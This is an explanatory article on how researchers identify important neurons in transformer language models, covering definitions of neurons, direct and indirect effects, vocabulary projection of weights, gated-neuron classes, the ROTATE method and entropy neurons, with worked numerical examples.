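# How important neurons in language models are identified, and how far the methods can be trusted

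## What is a neuron in a language model, and what makes one important?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It contains many small units called neurons, each of which computes a single number from the text so far. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model used in much of the research, has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, or about 459,000 in total. Researchers rank neurons by importance to shrink a model by deleting the least important ones, to change a behaviour by editing a few, or to trace how the model arrives at an answer. Their rankings often differ, partly because researchers use both "neuron" and "important" in several senses.

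### From tokens to predictions

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each in an embedding matrix. It then keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, at every position in the sequence. Each layer adds the outputs of an attention block and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block to that vector. Many papers call the MLP a feed-forward network (FFN). The attention block carries information from earlier positions to later ones, while the MLP block works on one position at a time.

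A normalization step rescales the stream before it enters a block. The common version, RMSNorm, divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies each entry by a learned gain, so the block receives the direction of the stream but not its length. After the last layer, the model normalizes once more and multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary. This gives the logits, one score per possible next token, and softmax turns them into probabilities.

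### Inside the MLP block

In older models such as GPT-2, the MLP turns a normalized input x into an output y in two steps:

a = σ(W_in x)

y = W_out a

Here σ is a nonlinear function that acts on each entry separately (bias terms are left out). Neuron i is the i-th entry of the hidden vector a, together with the i-th row of W_in and the i-th column of W_out. The row holds the neuron's reading weights, so the activation a_i is large when x points in the direction of that row. The column holds its writing weights, and the neuron's whole contribution to the residual stream is a_i times this column.

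Most recent models use a gated version, which replaces the first step with

a = σ(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_in x)

where ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. A gated neuron therefore has two reading vectors and one writing vector. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, examined twelve models of this kind, among them Llama, OLMo, Mistral and Qwen with the variant called SwiGLU and Gemma with the closely related GeGLU. They point out that strong activations of a gated neuron can have either sign. Suppose the gate vector gives 2 and the input vector gives −3. The nonlinear function in SwiGLU turns the 2 into about 1.76, the activation comes to about −5.3, and the neuron subtracts its writing vector from the stream. On another text, where the input vector gives +3, the same neuron adds it.

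### Different units under one name

"Neuron" usually means a hidden coordinate of the MLP, and it has that meaning from here on. *Language-Specific Neurons* (2024) uses this definition, though it describes a neuron as a column of the first matrix because its formula puts the input on the left. *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Yu and Ananiadou, 2023) uses it too, but also counts the columns of each attention head's output matrix as "attention neurons".

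Other studies define a neuron differently. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) defines it as one output row of any weight matrix in the attention or MLP blocks, and explicitly not as an activation unit. Under this definition, the effect of removing a neuron depends on which matrix it belongs to. Zeroing a row of W_gate or W_in silences one hidden neuron, because one factor of its activation becomes zero. Zeroing a row of W_out leaves every hidden neuron active but removes one coordinate of what the whole block writes to the residual stream.

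An older, broader usage of "neuron" also includes residual-stream coordinates. In their survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021), Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi use the word for any single output dimension of any component, so a layer of BERT base has 768 neurons. Sometimes the unit must be different, judging by the reported count. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025), Qin, Yu and colleagues report that five "critical neurons" make up 2.21 in a hundred million of the neurons in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. That implies some 226 million units, nearly 500 times the number of MLP hidden coordinates in a Llama model of this size. Their main result, that disabling three units can wreck a model with 72 billion parameters, is therefore not evidence about three neurons in the usual sense.

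### Important for what?

A neuron is often called important if disabling it raises the model's general loss, its average error in predicting ordinary text. Researchers usually report this as perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, where lower is better. When Qin and colleagues disabled their five units in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 10.88 to about 1.5 million.

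A neuron can also be important for one behaviour, such as making a verb agree with its subject. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) scores each neuron for such a task by multiplying how much its activation differs between two contrasting inputs (say "keys" and "key") by the gradient, which measures how sensitive the model's result is to that neuron. Many neurons respond differently to singular and plural nouns but don't affect the choice of verb, so they get a low score.

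In the narrowest sense, a neuron's importance is its effect on the probability of a single token on a single prompt. Yu and Ananiadou score a neuron by how much the log probability of the correct token rises when they add the neuron's output to the residual stream. In their example, a vocabulary of four tokens has logits of 1, 2, 3 and 4, which gives the first token a probability of 3%. A neuron that adds 3, 1, 1 and 1 to these logits raises that probability to 20%, and so does one that adds 6, 4, 4 and 4, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. A neuron's effect on a token's probability therefore depends not only on how much it adds to that token's logit, but also on what it adds to the other logits and what the rest of the stream already contains.

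The same neurons can be important in one sense and unimportant in another. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) found six neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, spread over six layers, that promote words beginning with a vowel after the article "an". When they set the six activations to zero on 8,000 prompts ending in "an", the median KL divergence from the original prediction (a measure of distance between probability distributions, zero if they are identical) was 4.99. Zeroing six random neurons changed almost nothing. After "Diagnostic services play an", the model's top prediction changed from "essential" to "crucial". But of the 20,339 other test prompts on which this group passed their causal tests, 99.7% ended in "an". If, for illustration, roughly one token in 300 is "an" and the group has no effect elsewhere,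 a divergence of 5 averages out to less than 0.02 over ordinary text. A search for neurons whose removal raises the general loss could easily miss all six.

Two neurons in layer 29 of the same model show another difference, between changing a token's probability and changing the model's top answer. They lower the probability of the token "fractions". On a prompt ending "we could conceivably give", removing them raises that probability from 21% to 74%, but "fractions" was already the top answer, so the top answer doesn't change.

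At the other extreme, Shilov and colleagues had to set aside 17 "always on" neurons, which ranked among the five most influential in their layer on more than a fifth of all prompts. Such a neuron may matter a great deal to the model overall, but finding it again on arithmetic prompts, for example, does not show how the model does arithmetic. Eswar and colleagues likewise argue that a selector, a scoring rule that ranks neurons, may find the generally important units but miss those behind a particular behaviour, and that it needs a separate test for each.

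A group of neurons can also be important even when no single member is. Removing any one of the six "an" neurons does almost no damage, because the others still support the prediction, but removing several at once does. Qin and colleagues saw something similar with their own kind of unit in a 70-billion-parameter model asked to name the capital of France. The probability of "Paris" was 74% with one unit masked, 46% with two, and 0.0005% with three. Ranking the units by removing them one at a time would have missed most of this effect.

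### Direct and indirect effects

A neuron's output can affect the logits directly, through the residual stream to the unembedding matrix, or indirectly, by changing the residual stream that later blocks take as input and therefore what those blocks write. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) define these direct and indirect effects in terms of interventions. A model with two MLP blocks is enough to illustrate both definitions.

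In this example, we track only the logit of "Paris" and ignore normalization. The stream starts with a value of 1 for this token. A neuron in the first block adds 2, and the second block responds to the neuron's contribution by adding −1, so the logit ends at 2. If we set the neuron to zero, the second block also adds 0, so the logit ends at 1. The neuron's total effect is the difference, 2 − 1 = 1.

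To get the direct effect, remove the neuron but hold the second block at the −1 it wrote originally. The logit falls from 2 to 0, so the direct effect is 2. For the indirect effect, keep the neuron and give the second block the output it has when the neuron is absent, namely 0. The logit rises from 2 to 3, which means that the route through the second block was costing 1: an indirect effect of −1. The two sum to the total. Other responses of the second block give very different results:

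| What the second block does | Neuron adds | Second block adds, with / without the neuron | Final logit, with / without | Direct | Indirect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancels half | 2 | −1 / 0 | 2 / 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Cancels everything | 2 | −2 / 0 | 1 / 1 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Steps in only if the neuron is missing | 2 | 0 / 2 | 3 / 3 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Passes on a signal that does not itself favour "Paris" | 0 | 3 / 0 | 4 / 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

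McGrath and colleagues call the second case erasure and the third self-repair, and they found both in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They removed whole attention or MLP layers, not individual neurons. When they removed a layer from the middle of the network, the later layers together made up for roughly 70% of the drop in the top token's logit. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), which also studied a Chinchilla model, took the 45 components with the highest direct effect and measured their total effect on 1,024 prompts. One attention head had a median total effect of zero, although its effect was substantial on some prompts. A high direct effect is therefore a reason to test a component, but it doesn't prove that the model's output depends on it.

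A neuron can also affect the output through the final normalization, without involving any later block. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes "entropy neurons", whose writing weights have little in common with the unembedding vector of any token. They act mostly by changing the length of the residual stream vector, which changes the factor by which the final normalization rescales all the logits. When that factor was held fixed, some of the six entropy neurons studied kept only a small fraction of their total effect. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the effect with the factor fixed did not differ significantly from the total effect.

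The residual stream at one position feeds directly into only the prediction made at that position. A neuron's activity on an earlier token can influence a later prediction only through attention, so its direct effect on that prediction is zero, however much the model relies on it.

### Weights, activations and the word "static"

Measures of a neuron's importance are either weight-only or activation-based. Weight-only measures use only the model's parameters. They can compare a neuron's reading weights with its writing weights, as Gerstner and Schütze do, or multiply the writing weights by the unembedding matrix to see which tokens they favour, which is called vocabulary projection. These methods run no text through the model, so the choice of text cannot bias the result. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) call them "data-free" in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*. Activation-based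 measures require running the model on text. The simplest record how strongly a neuron fires, while others use gradients to estimate how much it contributes to a chosen output.

Many papers call weight-only methods static, but some also apply the word to methods that require running the model. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, contrasts "static parameters" with "dynamic representations", which matches the division just given. Yu and Ananiadou also call their log-probability score static, although computing it requires running the model on a particular sentence to get the neuron's activation and the state of the residual stream. Their score is static only in the sense that it avoids the computation needed for gradients and repeated runs with interventions. *NEAT* (2025), a later paper on attributing concepts to neurons, uses the word in the same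 sense. Some of the rival scores that Yu and Ananiadou test under the same heading, such as the length of the writing vector, do come from weights alone. A claim that a "static" method beat another may therefore be about the amount of computation required, and doesn't necessarily bear on whether weights alone are enough.

### Why look at single neurons at all?

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. *DUNE* (2026) describes two in layer 16 of the small model Gemma 3 270M, one that responds to chemical, biological and software-related passages and another that responds to web styling and conversational prose. The usual explanation, also given in the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading them over overlapping sets of neurons. Much recent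 work therefore uses sparse autoencoders instead of studying individual neurons. These auxiliary networks learn to rewrite a model's activations as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once.

There is still a good argument for using neurons as the units of analysis. The MLP's nonlinear function acts on each hidden coordinate separately, which encourages the model's computations to line up with those coordinates. The coordinates of the MLP's output are under no comparable pressure. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested the idea on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. They looked for the smallest set of units that preserves the model's preference for the right verb form when all other units of the same kind are held at their average values. The sets of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than the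 sets of MLP output coordinates. With an improved attribution method, about 200 neurons reproduced nearly all of the preference, which is close to the number of sparse autoencoder features needed. Using neurons also avoids the reconstruction error that autoencoders leave, which nobody can interpret.

Single neurons can matter in this setting too. Arora and colleagues asked a model 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and varied the activation of one neuron in layer 23. In most cases, this alone could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state.

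It is less certain how far such findings extend. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) studies neurons that recur across independently trained models. Larger models have more of these neurons, and the neurons are more selective, but they make up a smaller share of the total. Shilov and colleagues searched ten million prompts for groups of up to 128 neurons. The groups they found could account for the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of held-out prompts, and of at least twelve layers on 3.3%. They leave open how much of the remainder cannot be reduced to small groups of neurons and how much their search missed.

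## What can the weights alone reveal about a neuron?

A neuron's reading and writing weights are vectors that stay the same for every text. Researchers can compare them with other fixed vectors in the model, such as those that represent tokens, and form a hypothesis about the neuron before running the model.

### Projecting a neuron onto the vocabulary

The most widely used comparison is vocabulary projection. It multiplies the neuron's writing vector w_out by the unembedding matrix W_U:

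z = W_U w_out

The result gives, for each token, the amount the neuron adds directly to that token's logit when its activation is 1. Researchers sort the tokens by this number and read a few dozen at each end of the list. A positive activation promotes the tokens at the top and suppresses those at the bottom, and a negative activation does the reverse. Gerstner and Schütze describe a neuron in layer 30 of OLMo-7B that predicts "when" through negative activations, so someone who read only the top of its list would miss what it does.

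A residual stream of three numbers and a vocabulary of three tokens are enough for an example. Let the unembedding vectors be (1, 0, 1) for "red", (1, 1, 1) for "blue" and (−1, 1, −1) for "seven", and let the neuron write (1, −1, 1). Multiplying entry by entry and adding up gives 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 for "red", 1 − 1 + 1 = 1 for "blue" and −1 − 1 − 1 = −3 for "seven". The neuron appears to promote colours and suppress a number. Suppose the rest of the stream gives the three tokens logits of 0, 1 and 2, and leave out normalization:

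| Activation | Added to "red", "blue", "seven" | Final logits | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 2 | 9%, 24%, 67% |
| 0.1 | 0.2, 0.1, −0.3 | 0.2, 1.1, 1.7 | 13%, 31%, 56% |
| 2 | 4, 2, −6 | 4, 3, −4 | 73%, 27%, 0.02% |
| −2 | −4, −2, 6 | −4, −1, 8 | about 0%, 0.01%, 99.99% |

At an activation of 0.1, the colours become slightly more likely, but "seven" remains the most likely answer. At 2, the most likely answer is "red", and at −2 "seven" has nearly all the probability. The projection is the same in every row because the weights fix only the direction of the neuron's effect, while the text determines its size and sign. As the activation increases, the probability of "blue" rises from 24% to 31% and then falls to 27%, even though its logit keeps rising, because the logit of "red" rises more.

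*Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* (Oh, Ahn and Yu, 2026) accounts for the final normalization before projecting the writing vector. It subtracts the vector's mean, as the older LayerNorm does, and multiplies the result by the learned gain. The normalization also divides by the size of the stream, but that size depends on the text, so no weight-only projection can include it.

Researchers can project the reading vectors in the same way to see which tokens' directions would activate the neuron. This assumes that the stream at that layer represents its content in directions that match the vocabulary. Avrahamy and colleagues chose their layers with this assumption in mind. In Gemma 2 2B, which uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, they used layers 4 and 18. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has separate matrices, they used layers 18 and 22, where the stream is closest to the unembedding.

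### From the logit lens to the weights

The idea goes back to the "logit lens", which a blogger called nostalgebraist described in 2020. The lens multiplies the residual stream at a middle layer by the unembedding matrix, as if the model ended there. The result is interpreted as a provisional prediction of the next token. The lens requires an input text because the residual stream is computed from one.

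*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to the MLP's weights. It treated each neuron's reading vector as a key that matches certain contexts, and its writing vector as the value that the key retrieves. According to Oh and colleagues, the projected values agreed with the contexts that trigger their keys far more often than expected by chance. In a 2022 follow-up, Geva and colleagues described the MLP's output as a sum of updates, each promoting a small set of related tokens. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar and colleagues, 2022) extended the approach to the weights of attention heads.

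### Summary statistics

Nobody can read 459,000 token lists, so researchers reduce each list to a few numbers. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, did this for GPT-2 models trained from five random starting points, and for several models of the Pythia family. They treat a neuron's projected logits as a distribution over the vocabulary, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Besides the variance σ², they compute

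skew = average of ((z − μ) / σ)³

kurtosis = average of ((z − μ) / σ)⁴

The cube keeps its sign, so skew shows whether the extreme tokens lie at the top or the bottom of the list. The fourth power gives most of the weight to a few extreme tokens. Here is what the formulas give for some invented neurons and a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens:

| What the neuron adds to the logits | Variance | Skew | Kurtosis |
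|---|---|---|---|
| +1 to ten tokens, 0 to the rest | 0.001 | 32 | 998 |
| −1 to ten tokens, 0 to the rest | 0.001 | −32 | 998 |
| +1 to half the tokens, −1 to the other half | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A bell-shaped spread with no pattern | 1 | 0 | 3 |

Gurnee and colleagues use the term "prediction neurons" for neurons like the one in the top row. One prediction neuron in GPT-2 medium raises the logits of whole numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years. Suppression neurons have high kurtosis and negative skew. For example, one lowers the logits of every token containing an opening parenthesis. Partition neurons have high variance because they shift the logits of most of the vocabulary, for instance by favouring tokens that begin with a space over tokens that don't.

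Prediction neurons become increasingly common from about the middle of the network until the last layers, where suppression neurons suddenly outnumber them. All five GPT-2 medium runs showed this pattern, and five Pythia models between 410 million and 6.9 billion parameters looked much the same. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) reports the same order in a study that includes the newer Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2. Late MLP layers therefore build a prediction by suppressing tokens as well as by promoting them, which corrects the 2022 account.

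The projection cannot show when a neuron fires. Gurnee and colleagues also recorded activations, and found that suppression neurons fire far more often when the next token belongs to the set they suppress. They suspect that these neurons respond when such a token is plausible but not certain, and that they make the final probabilities sharper or better calibrated (closer to how often each token actually comes next). Someone with only the token list might instead guess that a neuron that suppresses years fires where no year could follow.

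One statistic that doesn't involve the vocabulary is the weight norm, the summed squared length of the neuron's reading and writing vectors. Training with weight decay penalizes large weights, so a neuron that keeps them is presumably useful enough to offset the penalty. Neurons that recurred across the five GPT-2 runs tended to have large norms. A large norm is therefore a reason to examine a neuron, but it reveals little about what the neuron does. Most of the neurons with the very largest norms activated mainly on the token that marks the beginning of the sequence. The neuron with the 15th largest norm in GPT-2 medium was an entropy neuron. It had the lowest logit variance in the model, so a ranking by projection would have put it last.

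The other statistic is the cosine between a neuron's reading and writing vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. In GPT-2 and Pythia-160M, almost all neurons that fire on a very large share of tokens have nearly opposite vectors, and most of these neurons are in the first quarter of the network. Gurnee and colleagues listed this among the results they could not explain.

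### Comparing what a neuron reads with what it writes

Gerstner and Schütze built a classification of gated neurons on this cosine. If a neuron detects the direction for "review" and writes in that same direction, it strengthens a guess the model has already made. If it writes in the opposite direction, it weakens the guess. A gated neuron has two reading vectors, w_gate and w_in, so there are more cases. They count a cosine as clearly different from zero if it is above 0.5 or below −0.5:

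| | w_gate aligned with w_out, either way | w_gate not aligned with w_out |
|---|---|---|
| w_in points the same way as w_out | Enrichment | Conditional enrichment |
| w_in points the opposite way | Depletion | Conditional depletion |
| w_in is aligned neither way | Proportional change | Orthogonal output |

The sign of the cosine between w_gate and w_out doesn't matter, because flipping the signs of both w_in and w_out reverses it without changing the neuron's output. In the conditional classes, the gate responds to something other than "review", such as whether a verb is expected next, and the neuron strengthens or weakens "review" only when the gate opens.

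Two random directions in a stream of 3,072 numbers, the size in Llama 3.2 3B, have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so the threshold of 0.5 is far beyond chance. But a cosine of 0.3 is also far beyond chance, and a neuron with that value is still classed as "orthogonal output". Gerstner and Schütze noticed in their plots that many neurons in this class cluster clearly above or below zero.

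About a quarter of the neurons in Llama 3.2 3B write along a direction they also read, and in layers 7 to 11 about half do. More than 80% of these are conditional enrichment neurons. In all twelve models, the median cosine between w_in and w_out is positive in the early-middle layers and negative in the last ones. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that the early neurons add related concepts to a word the model has just read (for example, Dublin to Ireland), and that the late ones remove information no longer needed for the prediction. They had not yet tested this by ablation. The cosines are rarely close to 1, which fits the idea that the neurons add something related instead of a copy.

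Most neurons have nearly perpendicular gate and input vectors, yet in the case studies both vectors often detect the same concept. Perpendicular vectors can both be similar to a third vector. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have a cosine of about 0.7 with (1, 1). A neuron with two such vectors is strongly positive only when its input matches both, so it detects the concept more precisely than if the two vectors were the same. Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking. One example neuron promotes "well" and responds most strongly to "Oh" where "Oh, well" fits. Gerstner and Schütze chose their six main examples from the last layers for their clear token lists, so neurons with less clear lists may behave differently.

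*GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) compares the weights of one of the six with its activations on text. This depletion neuron, in the last layer of OLMo-7B, has a writing vector close to the token "again". Its two reading vectors are similar to each other and point the opposite way, to "not again". The weights therefore suggest that the two readings will usually have the same sign, which makes the activation positive. But over 20 million tokens, the gate was positive and the input negative 67.7% of the time, so the activation was usually negative. The clearest pattern was in the 17.3% of cases where both readings were negative. The nonlinear function turns a slightly negative gate value into a small negative number, which multiplies with the negative input to give a small positive activation that writes "again". On "once", for example, where "again" is a likely next word, the neuron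 reinforced "again", although it is classed by its weights as removing that token.

The gate's sign may also explain a disagreement between studies. Oh and colleagues trained small models without gates (29 to 405 million parameters) and found that most neurons' writing vectors point against their reading vectors. In the largest model, this holds for 83% of neurons, compared with half at random initialization. To check that training had created these pairings, they randomly reassigned the writing vectors among neurons 999 times. In every trained model, the original pairs matched better than those in any shuffled version. When they shuffled the writing vectors and resumed training, the writing vectors changed to match their new reading vectors.

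Their results look like the reverse of the enrichment that Gerstner and Schütze found in early-middle layers. In OLMo-1B, a gated model that appears in both studies, the median cosine is positive in those layers, but the sixteen strongest reader-writer pairs are opposed in every block except the last. The two studies cover different neurons and measure different things. Oh and colleagues take into account how the neuron responds on sample texts, and a gate that is usually slightly below zero reverses the relation between what w_in reads and what the neuron writes. In OLMo-7B, Gerstner and Schütze found that the higher a neuron's cosine, the less often its gate is positive. Some neurons that look like enrichment judging by their weights may therefore do the opposite much of the time, though weakly.

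Oh and colleagues also found that few neurons in their models move the next-token logits, and that most of those few are in the last blocks. Most neurons act on the reading vectors of later blocks, so vocabulary projection describes only a minority. The weights can still reveal some of these indirect effects. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) scores each neuron in GPT-2 by how strongly its writing vector feeds into five induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. Holding the 1,000 top-scoring neurons, 2.7% of the model's total, at their average activation reduced GPT-2's gain from induction by 19.5%. Doing the same to random sets with the same number of neurons per layer reduced the gain by 0.1%, and by 0.9% at worst, so the score does find neurons that matter. The top 100 accounted for less than 1%, which shows that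 the influence is spread over hundreds of neurons.

### Splitting one neuron into several directions

Vocabulary projection gives one list per vector, but a polysemantic neuron may represent several concepts. Avrahamy and colleagues developed ROTATE to separate these concepts. It relies on the observation that neurons with one clear concept tend to have high kurtosis. The researchers compared a set of neurons from earlier work, whose removal damages a model's knowledge of a particular concept, with random neurons from the same layers. The median neuron in the set had higher kurtosis than 90% of the random neurons in Llama 2 7B and 95% in OLMo-7B.

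ROTATE looks for vectors that stay close to the neuron's weight vector w but have a much more sharply peaked token list. It works as follows:

1. Reflect w to get a new vector v of the same length.
2. Project v onto the vocabulary to get its logits z.
3. Adjust the reflection by gradient descent to lower the loss −λ log(1 + kurtosis(z)) + 1 − cos(v, w). The first term rewards a peaked list and the second keeps v near w, with λ setting the balance. Kurtosis here has 3 subtracted, so that a bell curve scores zero.
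4. Save v as a "vocabulary channel", mask the tokens that stand out in its list, and start again.

The experiments ran up to 50 rounds per vector. The masking in step 4 is essential. Without it, 20 rounds kept finding much the same direction and recovered 19% of the original vector's length, compared with 78% with masking.

ROTATE splits a neuron in layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B into channels. The neuron's activation is positive on code with comparison operators and minus signs, and one of its gate channels contains "negative". Its activation is negative on phrases such as "it wasn't until 1817", and another gate channel contains "until". On the output side, one channel has "wasn't" and "didn't" at its bottom end, and another has "until" there. A negative activation promotes these tokens.

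In a sample of 20 neurons, 97% of the channels' top tokens were outside the top 200 in the neuron's plain projection, and their median rank there was about 122,000 out of 256,000. Avrahamy and colleagues take this as evidence that ROTATE uncovers hidden content. But a token picked at random would have about the same median rank, so tests of the neuron's behaviour are needed to show that it has anything to do with these tokens.

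For those tests, they drew 100 random neurons from each of the four layers and had a language model describe every channel. To measure faithfulness, another prompt produced 40 sentences that fit the description and 40 that don't, and a channel passed if the neuron fired significantly more on the former. To measure completeness, they took texts that strongly activate the neuron and found the channel closest to the state of the stream. A language model then had to pick that channel's description from five, where guessing gives 20%. The rival was a sparse autoencoder, from which they took the 15 features best aligned with the neuron's weights:

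| | Llama, layer 18 | Llama, layer 22 | Gemma, layer 4 | Gemma, layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness: ROTATE | 71% | 58% | 46% | 47% |
| Faithfulness: better autoencoder variant | 49% | 46% | 34% | 37% |
| Faithfulness: random | 25% | 20% | 17% | 24% |
| Completeness: ROTATE | 55% | 49% | 55% | 60% |
| Completeness: better autoencoder variant | 44% | 41% | 42% | 49% |
| Completeness: random | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

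ROTATE scores highest in every column, though in Gemma more than half of its channels fail the faithfulness test. It may lead in completeness partly because a good match for a text is easier to find among up to 50 channels than among 15 features. A simpler weight-only method, which took the top 50 tokens of the plain projection as one concept, the next 50 as another, and so on, did much worse. On 20 Gemma neurons it scored 10% for faithfulness and 4% for completeness, both below chance, so reading further down a neuron's token list evidently does not reveal its other concepts.

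Avrahamy and colleagues also removed single channels from the weights. Removing the gate channel that matched a text brought the neuron's activation on that text close to zero, while removing a different one left it nearly unchanged. To test the output side, they inserted the writing vector into a prompt in place of a word and had the model decode it into text. Removing a channel made that channel's tokens 87% to 90% less frequent, while removing a different one made them 14% to 24% more frequent on average, with wide variation between cases.

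The last test used one description per neuron, combined from its channel descriptions, for 150 neurons in layers 12, 18 and 22 of Llama 3.1 8B. A language model judged which of two descriptions better explained an activation, and a win counted only if the model chose the same description after their order was swapped. One baseline was a pipeline that writes candidate descriptions from strongly activating texts and keeps the one that best predicts the activations. On texts ranked 100 to 500 by activation, ROTATE's descriptions won 63% to 69% of these comparisons. The other baseline combined 20 top texts with the plain projection of the reading vectors, and it nearly tied with ROTATE on the 100 strongest texts.

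These comparisons don't fully separate weights from activations, because the model that described ROTATE's channels was also given some texts that activate them. Breadth may also have helped some descriptions win, because a list of many topics has more chances to match a text. One winning description listed sleep, dreaming, bursting, hanging and code that filters arrays, and it beat a description that mentioned mainly sleep when the text was a line of C++.

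### Data, cost and rare inputs

Using weights spares researchers the choice of a dataset. Weights also describe the direct effect of one unit on another in every context where the two appear, as Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* explains. A description based on activations applies primarily to the texts that produced them. In the comparison above, the method that combined texts with projections used texts from a collection called the Pile. It nearly matched ROTATE on the strongest Pile examples but fell further behind on texts from another collection, FineWeb.

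For a whole model, simple measures of the weights take less computing time than recording the neurons' activity on text, but ROTATE takes more. Projecting the writing vectors of all 459,000 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B takes about 5 × 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations, or seconds on a modern GPU, and computing cosines between a neuron's own vectors takes far less. ROTATE takes 6.7 hours on an H100 GPU for one Llama layer, or about 214 hours for all 32. Gerstner and Schütze recorded every neuron of OLMo-7B on 20 million tokens in about 120 hours on an older A100, with code they say they could have made faster.

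Weights should also have an advantage on rare inputs. If a neuron responds to a word that occurs once in ten million tokens, a sample of two million will probably not contain the word, but the neuron's reading vector still points towards it. The tests of ROTATE did not check this advantage, because none singled out rare inputs. The texts from the Pile and FineWeb were among those that activated a neuron most strongly in an ordinary sample, and a language model wrote the sentences for the faithfulness test to fit a channel's description. The argument applies only to neurons whose weights line up with the vocabulary, which excludes entropy neurons and those that respond to a token's position.

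## When do the weights give a wrong picture?

Entropy neurons can strongly change how confident a model is, yet they seem to do almost nothing when researchers project their output weights onto the vocabulary. Large weights can also link two units that never affect each other on real text, so the connection looks important when it isn't. A better way of reading the weights corrects some of these errors, but correcting the others requires running the model.

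### How a neuron can matter without favouring any token

Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. It is zero if one token has all the probability and highest if all tokens are equally likely. Entropy neurons change this spread mainly through the divisor in the final normalization.

Take a stream of four numbers, (4, 2, 0, 0), and three tokens. After normalization, the first three coordinates are the logits of the three tokens, and no token reads the fourth. The root mean square of the stream is √((16 + 4) / 4) = √5, or about 2.24, so the logits are 1.79, 0.89 and 0. Now let a neuron write to the fourth coordinate only:

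| Neuron adds to the fourth coordinate | Root mean square | Logits | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.24 | 1.79, 0.89, 0 | 63%, 26%, 11% |
| 5 | 3.35 | 1.19, 0.60, 0 | 54%, 30%, 16% |
| 10 | 5.48 | 0.73, 0.37, 0 | 46%, 32%, 22% |
| −10 | 5.48 | 0.73, 0.37, 0 | 46%, 32%, 22% |

The neuron adds nothing to any token's score before normalization, so its vocabulary projection is all zeros. It still lowers the top probability from 63% to 46%, because it makes the stream vector longer, and normalization then divides by a larger number, which shrinks the logits without changing the tokens' ranking. The effect also depends on what the stream already contains. If another component had already written 10 to the fourth coordinate, a neuron that writes −10 there would cancel it and bring the top probability back up to 63%.

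The fourth coordinate in this example is a null space of the unembedding matrix, meaning that the matrix turns anything written there into zero. GPT-2 Small has a near-null space, even though its unembedding matrix maps a stream of 768 numbers to 50,257 logits, which leaves room for every direction to affect some token. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues found it in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* using singular value decomposition. This method finds 768 perpendicular directions in the stream and gives each a singular value, the factor by which the matrix stretches a vector in that direction. From about the 755th direction on, the singular values are close to zero. These last dozen directions form the near-null space, and the six entropy neurons that the researchers studied write almost exclusively into it.

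The size of this space seems to depend on how the model was trained. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of Pythia 160M that differ only in dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network. The version with dropout had lower singular values, especially among the ten or so smallest.

### Finding entropy neurons from their weights

Two weight-only scores can find these neurons. LogitVar measures how much a neuron's influence differs between tokens:

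LogitVar = variance, over all tokens t, of cos(u_t, w_out)

Here u_t is the unembedding vector of token t and w_out is the neuron's writing vector. Because the formula uses cosines, the length of w_out doesn't affect LogitVar. A low LogitVar means the neuron adds almost nothing to any logit, or adds nearly the same amount to all of them, which barely changes the softmax output. In GPT-2 Small, Stolfo and colleagues selected neurons with a low LogitVar and a large weight norm.

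The other score, ρ, measures the overlap with the near-null space directly:

ρ = ‖V₀ᵀ w_out‖ / ‖w_out‖

V₀ contains the k directions with the smallest singular values. The score ρ is 1 if the neuron writes only into this near-null space and 0 if it writes only outside it. With k = 12 in GPT-2 Small, a random vector would score about √(12/768), or 0.125. The weights do reveal entropy neurons, since the neurons with the highest ρ in GPT-2 Small and Llama 2 7B were also those that acted mainly through the final normalization.

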